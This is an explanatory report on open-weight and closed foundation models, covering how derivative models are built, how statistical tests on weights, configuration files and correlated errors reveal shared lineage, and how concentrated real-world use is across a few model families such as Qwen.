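# Open-weight and closed foundation models and the diversity of the models beneath AI applications

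## What open weights and closed APIs are, and why the number of underlying models matters

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that the developer or others then adapt to many uses, from drafting contracts to writing code. Most AI applications run on one, and customers often do not know which. For example, a law firm might subscribe to Tenet, a legal model from the software company Harvey, while an engineering company picks Kimi K3 inside Devin, a coding tool from the company Cognition. Both customers would depend on Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*, Harvey made Tenet by training Kimi K3 further for long legal tasks. Devin offers the same model under its original name, according to Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*. If Kimi K3 has a blind spot, it may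 affect both customers.

The number of separately built models matters most when people rely on one system to catch what another misses. Suppose two models each make a mistake on 5% of the documents they review. If the mistakes are independent, both models fail on the same document 0.25% of the time, or once in 400. If the models are copies, they fail together 5% of the time, or once in 20, and the second review catches nothing the first missed. On a larger scale, the concern is monoculture, in which many users or decision-makers depend on the same model or near copies of it, so that one flaw affects all of them.

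### Closed APIs, open weights and open source

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds, and training adjusts them. With a closed API (application programming interface), the developer keeps the weights secret, on its own servers or a licensed host's, and customers pay for the model's responses to the text they send. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may download and run them. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* points out that whoever downloads them gains control and also becomes responsible for servers, security, updates and legal compliance.

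"Open-weight" and "closed" describe individual models, and one company can offer both kinds. The model table of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b under open weights and its GPT-5 under API access, and Alibaba also has models in both categories. A model sold through an API can still be open-weight. Fireworks, a hosting company, sells API access to Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model whose weights anyone can download.

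Open-source AI in the strict sense requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires information about the training data, the code and the parameters, enough for an outsider to use, study, modify and share the system. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) compares open weights to a frozen dinner and open source to the cookbook. Few developers release everything the definition requires. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reviewed sixteen notable open releases for *The state of open source AI* (2026) and found none with the required information about training data. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a Swiss public consortium did release a national model with its weights, data and training code, and the research institute AI2 does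 the same for its OLMo models. Access to training data matters for assessing diversity because without it, an outsider cannot directly check whether two models learned from the same text.

### How one model becomes another

An upstream model is a foundation model that other models or applications are built on. A derivative is a model made by altering existing weights, and its base model is the upstream model those weights came from. Developers mostly use six operations to build one model from another.

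Pretraining creates the weights from scratch. The developer takes an enormous body of text, hides part of it (usually the next word), and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the hidden part well. This is the expensive step. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It is also the step that creates a new upstream model.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on narrower material, which changes its weights. Only someone who has the weights can do this, but the developer of a closed model can do it for a customer on its own servers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, did much more than light fine-tuning to create its model Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor started from Kimi K2.5 and resumed pretraining on data that was mostly code. Cursor used most of the computing power for this stage on sequences of 32,000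 tokens (fragments of words), then extended them to 256,000 and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

Cursor did not mention in its launch post that its model was built on Kimi. Users worked it out, and a Cursor vice president, Lee Robinson, then confirmed it and said Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the computing spent on the final model, as reported in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Moonshot also confirmed the arrangement and called it an authorized commercial partnership, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. So a company can do about three quarters of the training itself and still have started from somebody else's weights. Robinson's figure does not show how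 much of Kimi's behaviour remained in the final model.

An adapter leaves the base weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. In the common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the engineer keeps a large matrix of weights *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, under 1% of that. AI Central reports that training takes hours on one high-end graphics processor. Both training and using the adapter require the base weights.

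Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run but somewhat less accurate. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, and would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Moonshot distributes it in a 4-bit format that takes up about 1.56 terabytes, a figure from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Quantizing a model requires its weights and produces a near copy of the original.

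Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. The engineer needs the weights of every model, and the models must have the same architecture. Merging tends to work well only when the models also share a base model, because networks trained from different starting points store what they have learned in different places. A merged model therefore combines several models but usually traces back to one base model.

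Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends questions to a "teacher" model and trains a "student" to reproduce the answers. It is the only one of the six that lets a developer draw on an existing model without holding its weights. A closed API is enough, though closed developers commonly forbid the practice in their terms of use. A student pretrained from scratch can still acquire the teacher's tendencies. Distillation is hard for outsiders to prove. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* described Kimi K3's weaker results in mathematics and in a British test of cyber skills as a possible sign of distillation. That is thin evidence, because training less on mathematics and hacking would produce the same pattern.

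Release names do not reliably show how many underlying models there are. Epoch AI's table lists Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 separately, but Handy AI describes K3 as Moonshot's first new model since K2, with the releases in between produced by further training of the same trillion-parameter base. An assessor needs each model's lineage, the record of which models' weights or outputs it came from, but developers do not always publish it.

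### From access to shared failure

Whether developers publish model weights or sell access affects how many upstream models exist and find users. Commercial and technical incentives make those models more or less alike, which determines whether they fail together.

Open weights can either increase or limit the diversity of the models beneath applications. Harvey had for years routed its customers' work through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Its own model, Tenet, is built on a Moonshot model, so the number of upstream models beneath legal software may well have risen. The number in the world did not change, because Harvey used weights that already existed. Building cheap derivatives can also be a step towards training a new model. After building two models on Kimi K2.5, Cursor said in May 2026 that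 it was training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. The newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models against a far more crowded open field, but adoption in the open field still concentrates on a few.

Developers' incentives affect how similar their models are, even when the models share no weights. Developers compete on the same benchmarks, train on much of the same public text and can distill from the same leading models, which makes their models more similar. But a developer that wants to stand out has reasons to try a new architecture, as Moonshot did with K3, or to specialize.

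How much the similarity between models matters depends on how a system fails. Two models from rival laboratories may give the same wrong answer to the same question, and researchers have measured how often that happens. Outages depend instead on where a model runs. When a closed provider's servers stop, every application that calls them stops, while downloaded copies of Kimi K3 keep running whatever happens at Moonshot. That independence becomes a drawback when someone discovers a flaw in the weights, because Moonshot cannot replace the copies on other people's machines, whereas the developer of a closed model can replace it for everyone at once.

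### The homogenization argument of 2021

The concern predates the current products. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" in a Stanford University report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, to suggest something unfinished that others build on. They summed up the significance of these models as emergence, meaning that a system's behaviour arises from training without being designed, and homogenization, meaning that the same methods come to serve more and more applications.

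"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" presented homogenization as the latest stage of a thirty-year history. From the 1990s, machine learning let one generic algorithm, such as logistic regression, serve many applications, though experts still had to write special code to prepare the inputs for each. After about 2010, deep learning removed the need for much of that code and let a single network architecture serve many tasks, but developers still trained a separate network for each. With foundation models, many applications could share the trained model itself. By 2021, almost all of the best language-processing systems were adaptations of a handful of models, among them BERT, RoBERTa, BART and T5.

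Bommasani and colleagues saw large benefits in this, because an improvement to one of those models reached the whole field at once. Fields with little data of their own, such as medicine and law, stood to gain most. But every adapted model would also inherit the defects of its foundation model, which made the foundation model a single point of failure. Emergence increased this risk, because nobody could list in advance the flaws of a system whose behaviour nobody had designed.

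The argument was a forecast based on the structure of the field, without measurements of how often adapted models failed together. Its strongest claim, that all adapted models blindly inherit any flaw in their base model, goes too far for a model like Composer 2, which received most of its training after it left its base. Anyone could download the weights of BERT, RoBERTa, BART and T5. The homogenization of 2021 came about largely through open weights, when closed APIs were a novelty, so publishing weights does not guarantee variety.

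### How far open models trail closed ones

The number of models a buyer can realistically choose from depends on how good the open ones are. As of December 2026, closed models lead. Mozilla reported that on September 1 they held the top four places on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and open models held the next four. The leading open model is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot announced it in October and scheduled the release of its weights for November 4. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored higher than OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra on the same index. Epoch AI's latest overall estimate, from May, is that open models trail closed ones by four months. For cyber skills alone, its *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October.

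*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open models have trailed the best closed models by a mean of 8 points since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on November 18, 2025, so Moonshot was at least five months behind. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and widened Kimi K2.6's gap with the top closed model from about 6 points to nearly 8. These scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159.

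Mozilla used a different method to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Its data came from METR, a research nonprofit that rates a model by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Mozilla's fit shows that length doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

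Open models trail closed ones by more on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and if open developers do so more, the public figures understate the lag. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, roughly in line with Epoch AI's later number. For a buyer whose work does not resemble a public benchmark, 4 months is probably the low end.

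The lag Mozilla measured is smaller than most downloaders would see on their own machines, because Mozilla tested the models on hosted services. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that can run on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that can run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 calls for 64 or more processors. Many customers will therefore use the strongest open models through somebody else's API, as they would a closed model.

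## Finding out whether two models are separate

Whether two models count as separate depends on which failure a customer is worried about. Suppose two companies each train a chatbot from scratch on the same web pages. The chatbots have different weights, so an attack tuned to one chatbot's weights may fail on the other, but both may repeat a false claim that was common on those pages.

### Five levels of separateness

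Two models can be separate in their weights, their training data, the models they learned from, their developer or their hosting.

| Level | Two models share it when | A failure it would spread | A failure it would not spread by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One derives from the other, or both derive from the same base model | A hidden trigger that someone planted in the base model | An outage at one host, if the copies run in different places |
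| Training data | Their developers trained them on much of the same text | A false claim that the text repeats | A flaw that one developer introduced in fine-tuning |
| Models they learned from | Both learned from the same teacher's outputs | The teacher's habitual wrong answers | An outage at the teacher's developer |
| Developer | One company makes both | A change of policy on what the models refuse | A bug in the training of only one of them |
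| Hosting | Both run on the same servers or cloud service | An outage | A wrong answer to a legal question |

Contracts and company records usually settle the last two rows. The second and third rows are the hardest to check, because few developers publish their training data or say which models they distilled from. Most available methods check for shared weights, which outsiders can test directly if the developers have published the weights.

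### What developers declare

The easiest evidence to get is the developer's own account. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights, uploaders can name the model they started from in a field called base_model. The field is optional and nobody verifies it, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA*, which describes a lineage-checking tool. The site held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and an earlier survey they cite found that over 60% of the site's models listed no parent.

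If a model's base_model field is empty, an assessor can't tell whether the uploader trained the model from scratch or skipped the field. A developer's admission that a model derives from another is more credible than a denial, because developers seldom gain by crediting somebody else's model, while those who look original gain prestige and public grants. In June 2024, for example, outsiders showed that Llama3-V had largely copied another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. When Bin Adil and Aamir needed models with known family relations to test their tool, they ignored the base_model field and accepted only parentage that the publishing organization's own documents confirmed.

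### Configuration files and tokenizers

An open-weight release includes a configuration file, which software reads to build the network before loading the weights. The file lists the type of architecture, the number of layers and their width. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change these, so the file often reveals a base model that the announcement didn't mention.

The Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 on March 17, 2026, and a government programme covered part of the training cost. Rakuten (2026) described a model of about 700 billion parameters that drew on "the best from the open source community", but named no base model, as Coinlive also reported. Within a day, developers had opened the configuration file and found the architecture type "deepseek_v3", according to the technology site KOCPC. The width of 7,168 and the 61 layers also matched DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight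 model with 671 billion parameters. The same values appear in the configuration file of a known DeepSeek derivative on Hugging Face.

A configuration file shows a model's architecture but not where its weights came from. OpenLLaMA, for example, has the same dimensions as Meta's Llama but weights of its own. The matching size and Rakuten's credit to the open-source community make it much more likely that the company started from DeepSeek's weights than that it copied the design and trained new ones. Rakuten's and DeepSeek's weights are both public, so a direct comparison could confirm this.

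Tokenizers, which split text into the fragments a model reads, give a weaker hint because developers can reuse an existing tokenizer for a new model or fit a new one to an old model. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) did both in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. They trained four small models from scratch with a borrowed tokenizer. They also took Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, discarded its embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) and continued training it with a different tokenizer. Anyone comparing vocabularies would have taken the result for a new model, although everything except the embeddings came from Qwen.

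### Statistical tests on the weights

The strongest evidence comes from the models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) starts from the null hypothesis that two models' weights are statistically independent (θ₁ ⊥ θ₂). The hypothesis holds if the developers started training from separately drawn random numbers. Models that start this way count as independent even if they were trained on identical text or one was distilled from the other's outputs.

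The test relies on the fact that the hidden units in a layer have no natural order. Shuffling them and moving their connections with them doesn't change what the network computes. Unit 17 of a fine-tuned copy corresponds to unit 17 of the original because fine-tuning adjusts the units without moving them around, whereas separately initialized networks have no such correspondence. The tester therefore shuffles the first model's units 99 times and measures how closely the original and each shuffled version resemble the second model. If the models are independent, the original order is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100. If it resembles the second model more closely than all 99 shuffles do, the p-value is 1/100, meaning that independent models would produce so high a rank only 1% of the time.

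Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version that can reach much smaller p-values. It matches each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, checks whether the matching preserves the original order, and combines the results across layers. They ran it on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. All 69 related pairs had p-values of about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, the limit of the computer's number format. Llama 2 and Amber, an independently trained model, had a p-value of 0.36. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

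So the test can detect a common origin long after the models have diverged. But a tiny p-value is only strong evidence that two models share an origin, and does not measure how much behaviour they still share. For a heavily retrained model such as Cursor's Composer 2, an assessor would have to separately measure the failures it shares with its base model.

Someone can hide a derivative from this test by shuffling its hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues built a second test for that case, which also works when the architectures differ. It matches the two models' hidden units twice, using a different set of signals within the layer each time, and checks whether the matchings agree. It still detected a Llama 2 derivative after the researchers had retrained its feed-forward layers from scratch, one at a time. Its output isn't mathematically guaranteed to be a valid p-value, though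 it behaved like one on 141 independent pairs. Neither test can show whether one model derives from the other or both derive from a third.

#### Comparing embeddings

Zhang and Goldstein's test needs only the two embedding tables to begin with. It takes the tokens that both models have in common and finds the rotation that best fits one table to the other. If the models are related, each column of one table lines up with a column of the other. The test scores this alignment with a number *c*, which can be at most *n*, the number of columns, and estimates the p-value as

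p ≈ *n*! × exp(−*c*²/2).

The factor *n*! accounts for all the ways of pairing up the columns. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, *n* is 896, so the estimate falls below 1 only when *c* exceeds about 102. In the tokenizer experiment, *c* was 94.5 after 1.64 billion tokens of retraining, and the test did not detect the relation because the new embeddings had not been trained enough. After 12 billion tokens, *c* was 325.9, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

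Adding random noise to the embeddings is a poor way to hide a model's origin. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embeddings themselves to Llama-3.2-3B, its score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 54% to 26%, close to guessing, while the alignment stayed above 99% of its maximum. They concede that some combinations of transformations might escape detection. They also found no significant relation between DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, so applications built on these two models have separate weights.

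#### Relations short of a shared base

A yes-or-no test also misses looser relations. Developers often release a series of models in several sizes, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the same pipeline. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tried to distinguish such pairs from unrelated models and from models with a shared base. They measured the overall magnitude of the weights in each layer and correlated these measurements between models. Across more than 110 pairs, this method separated the three groups more clearly than the older methods they tried. A buyer worried about shared training data has reason for concern if two models belong to the same series, even if they share no base.

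A merged model is roughly an average of its parents, so Bin Adil and Aamir could estimate each parent's share from small samples of the merged model's weights. For one merge with a published recipe, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares. Weight tests of this kind cannot detect distillation.

### Two disputes over training from scratch

#### Pangu and Qwen

On July 4, 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, whereas Qwen2.5-14B uses all of them. The group alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen by initializing the larger model with the smaller one's weights and then training it further.

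In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated how widely the weights spread around their average in four attention matrices in every layer, which gave each model four curves from first layer to last. The curves of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. As a control, the group showed that a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own models kept curves similar to the original's. The accusers also pointed to a line in Huawei's code that credited copyright to "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025). That line is evidence of borrowed code, which is common and often legal, but it is weak evidence that the weights were copied.

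Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was not "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had developed and trained the model independently, and that the model was the first large-scale one built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged using open-source code but said it had licensed and marked the code properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The accusers' analysis disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub.

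The correlation is serious evidence. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison of methods on a public benchmark, Yoon and colleagues' method classified 99.6% of cases correctly. But it gives a similarity score with no built-in error rate, and some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9. Chen and colleagues found that it does poorly at distinguishing same-series models from unrelated ones. Huawei denied the claim but didn't provide training records that outsiders could check. Derivation looks more likely than not, but the verdict remains "cannot tell", and Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu's origin as unclear. Because Huawei published the weights, an assessor could run a further test that gives a p-value and can handle upcycled models.

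#### Solar and GLM

The accusation in South Korea was discredited within days. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government contest to develop national foundation models, which the government originally planned to narrow from five teams to two, according to SemiAnalysis. Ko's evidence was the similarity of the two models' LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that rescale signals inside the network. KoreaTechDesk reported the similarity as 96.8%, while Sionic's own repository lists it as 0.99.

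Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, invited about 70 people from industry and government to a briefing the next day, where he showed them training logs and checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. According to Digital Today, he argued that LayerNorm made up only about 0.0004% of the model and tended to look alike in all language models. He also said that Solar's tokenizer shared only 80,000 of its 196,000 entries, or 41%, with the other model's. The tokenizer overlap is weaker evidence, because the same 80,000 entries are 53% of the other model's 150,000, and a developer can replace a tokenizer. Kim used "from scratch" to mean that Upstage had not reused trained weights, a definition that allowed borrowing ideas about architecture and the style of the code that runs the model.

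Sionic AI then redid its analysis in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* and withdrew the conclusion. The original measure, cosine similarity, compares the directions of two lists of numbers. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive, so the lists point in roughly the same direction even when their details differ. For example, (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one goes up where the other goes down. Subtracting each list's average first gives a correlation of −1. The same correction cut the similarity between Solar and GLM to about 0.01, while the similarity between GLM and INTELLECT-3, a model openly fine-tuned from GLM, stayed near 1.0. Before the correction, Microsoft's unrelated Phi model had also scored 0.99 against both Solar and GLM, so a single comparison with an unrelated model would have exposed the error at the start.

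Sionic rightly added that LayerNorm alone cannot settle whether the models are separate. The accusation has been dropped and the training records shown, so Solar's weights are probably separate, though a full test of the weights would make this more certain.

### When the weights are secret

A closed API hides the configuration file as well as the weights, so an outsider can check the developer's statement only by comparing the models' outputs.

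Comparing outputs can make separate models look related, or related models look separate. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which separately built models gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a derivative of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its next-word predictions than two independently trained models did. Questions about very rare material are a better test. In the Llama3-V case, investigators asked about ancient Chinese inscriptions on oracle bones, which few developers would have had in their training data. But to use this test, investigators have to know what unusual material the first model was trained on.

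*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents exact statistical tests that compare the suspect model's outputs with the original model's training data. The tester also needs either a large amount of text from the suspect model or the means to retrain multiple models. A developer could use the tests to investigate a suspected copy of its own model, but a customer comparing two closed products would not have the training data to run them.

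A customer can compare the models' wrong answers, because two good models will often agree when both are right, but there are several ways to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, using 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the business software company Writer, both missed about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100. They chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, differing on about four questions. Random guessing among the wrong options would produce 33% agreement. Even two Meta models, one built on the other, agreed on only 97%.

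Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. One product may have been running the other's model, or both may have come from the same base with hardly any further training. A mix-up in the leaderboard's records would also produce this pattern. The verdict on their lineage is therefore "cannot tell". Even so, a customer who wanted a second opinion on questions like these should have treated them as one model.

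### A procedure for reaching a verdict

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool to abstain when the evidence is weak, because they consider a false accusation the worst mistake. For someone assessing diversity, it is worse to rely on a backup that is really a copy, and an abstention does not prove that the two models are separate.

1. **Choose the level.** Decide which failure matters and find its row in the table. For developer and hosting, use contracts and company records. For training data and distillation, ask for documentation, and return "cannot tell" if the developer has none to show. For weights, continue with the steps below.
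2. **Read what the developers published.** If a developer names the other model as its base, or names the same base for both, return "derived". Treat a matching configuration file as a reason to test, and an empty base_model field as no evidence at all.
3. **Test the weights if both sets are available.** Use a method that suits the two architectures and fix the threshold in advance, for example p < 10⁻¹⁰. Run the same test on a pair known to be related and a pair known to be unrelated. If it gets either wrong, return "cannot tell". Otherwise return "derived" for a result below the threshold. Return "separate" for a result above it, unless there are signs that someone disguised the weights or replaced the part being tested, in which case return "cannot tell".
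4. **If either set is secret, ask for access before relying on outputs.** A regulator or a large buyer may be able to have an independent tester compare the weights in confidence, or inspect training logs and checkpoints as Upstage's visitors did. Without such access, return "cannot tell". Compare the models' wrong answers anyway, and if they nearly always coincide, do not use one model to check the other.

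## Counting the upstream models in use

According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, about 85.6% of the nearly three million model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Many of the popular repositories are derivatives or repackaged copies of one another, so even the number of popular repositories overstates how many upstream models people depend on. An assessor can get a better estimate by deciding what counts as one model, choosing a measure of use, crediting each derivative's use to its base model, and then calculating how concentrated the use is.

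### The concentration index and the effective number

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

*H* is 1 if everybody uses the same model and 0.25 if four models each have a quarter of the use. It is also the probability that two users picked at random depend on the same model, so it measures monoculture fairly directly. Competition authorities often multiply *H* by 10,000.

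The effective number of models is 1/*H*. Four models with equal shares have an effective number of 4. If one grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, *H* rises to 0.52 and the effective number falls to 1.9. Squaring the shares gives large ones most of the influence, so a long tail of rarely used models hardly changes the result. The effective number also cannot exceed 1/*s*², where *s* is the largest share.

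The index treats any two different models as completely unlike, so the effective number of models is too high when separately built models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Choosing the unit and the weight

Upstream models can be counted by checkpoint (one downloadable set of weights), base model, family or developer. As when comparing two models, the choice depends on the failure in question. Counting base models suits failures caused by a trigger hidden in the weights, while counting families or developers suits those caused by shared training data or a company's policies.

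The choice makes a large difference. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, track about 1,500 leading open language models, and they list the ten most downloaded ones with 10 to 50 billion parameters as of May 23, 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b led with 68.3 million downloads. Alibaba had released four of the others under the Qwen name. A further one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, carries DeepSeek's name, but DeepSeek made it by training a Qwen2.5 model on the outputs of its own R1. The same 276 million downloads give four different answers:

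| Unit | Number in the list | *H* | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 10 | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| Base model, assuming only the two Qwen2.5-32B models share one | 9 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| Developer named on the release | 6 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| Family, with DeepSeek's distilled model credited to Qwen | 5 | 0.33 | 3.0 |

DeepSeek's distilled model had only 9% of the downloads, but moving it to Qwen removes almost one whole effective model.

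Each model can be weighted by downloads, derivatives, tokens served or money spent. Derivatives are useful for studying inherited flaws, because each one may carry a defect of its base model. Tokens served come closest to measuring how much work would go wrong if a model failed. Spending is often the only figure available for closed models, but it gives an expensive model more weight than a cheap one doing the same work.

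An assessor also has to decide which kinds of model to count together. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman examined the 3,000 most downloaded models on July 9, 2026. The top model was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model that turns text into numbers for search, with 9.1% of the sample's downloads. The top ten had 24.8% and the top hundred had 53.4%. With those shares, the effective number of models could be as high as 83. But an embedding model cannot run a chatbot, so that figure does not show how many models a chatbot's owner could choose from.

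### Crediting derivatives to their base model

A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face downloads, gives an explicit rule for crediting each download to a developer. The researchers trace the downloaded model's listed parents back to a model with no known parent, and they credit that model's developer. If a model lists several parents, as a merged model may, they follow the first one listed. If the downloaded model lists no parents, they credit its uploader.

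This last rule makes the ecosystem look more diverse than it is, because it counts every undocumented derivative as an original model, and most models on the site list no parent. An assessor can reduce this error by checking the most-used models by hand, since they determine most of the index. For a merged model with a known recipe, splitting the credit by each parent's share would be more accurate than giving it all to the first parent.

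Without a rule like this, companies that only repackage models look like major developers. Unsloth publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of other developers' models, many of them Qwen's. It was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research.

### About two effective families among new derivatives

Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by the base_model field. They keep those with more than five downloads and leave out copies that somebody merely converted to run on a personal computer. In February 2026, Qwen was the base of 69% of new derivatives and Llama of 11%. The effective number depends a little on how the remaining 20% divides. If it all belongs to one family,

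*H* = 0.69² + 0.11² + 0.20² = 0.53,

and the effective number is 1.9. If it is finely scattered over many families, their squares are negligible, *H* is 0.49 and the effective number is 2.0. Two new derivatives picked at random therefore had about an even chance of coming from the same family.

February was unusual because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand describe a longer equilibrium, from May 2025 to March 2026, in which Qwen had a slowly growing share of 40% or more of new derivatives, Llama and Google's Gemma had about 10% each, and every other family had less. With Qwen at 40%, *H* is 0.18 if the remaining 40% is finely scattered and 0.22 if four more families have 10% each, so the effective number is between 4.5 and 5.6. The same report thus supports an effective number of about two or about five, depending on the period, and anyone quoting either should state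 the period. Both numbers are far smaller than the number of repositories.

The total stock of derivatives is less concentrated than February's additions. An undated table on Hugging Face lists the 20 organizations whose models have the most derivatives, about 424,000 in all. Qwen has 134,553, or 32%. When accounts belonging to the same company are combined, *H* is about 0.17 and the effective number is 6. But the table covers every kind of model, and third place belongs to Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. The table also counts a hobbyist's adapter the same as a model beneath a commercial product, and adapters make up 70% of Qwen's total.

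### Successive defaults

Qwen is the third family to dominate new derivatives since 2023. The French company Mistral reached a 57% share in December 2023 with two models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, and its share peaked at 44% in August. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that September and began to take share from both. The 1/*s*² ceiling limits the effective number to at most 3.1 at Mistral's peak, 5.2 at Llama's and 2.1 in February 2026.

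Developers have repeatedly converged on a single model family, but none has stayed the default for long. This turnover gives some protection against a flaw in any one family, because applications built in different years may use different families. The protection is weaker if developers move their old applications to the new default, and the count of new derivatives does not show how often they do.

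### Concentration since 2020

The longest record is Hugging Face's weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) obtained for *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models with 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total. They counted at most one download per user, model and day. Because old software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses, most of their results count only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

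Longpre and colleagues found high concentration before late 2022. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads, and the top hundred developers had over 90%. The paper gives the index in 2021 as about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but it has probably swapped the two. The United States had over 60% of downloads, which puts the index for countries above 0.36. The index for developers could reach 0.6 only if a single developer had more than 60% of downloads, which is more than Google, Meta and OpenAI had together. An *H* of 0.3 for developers would mean an effective number of a little over three.

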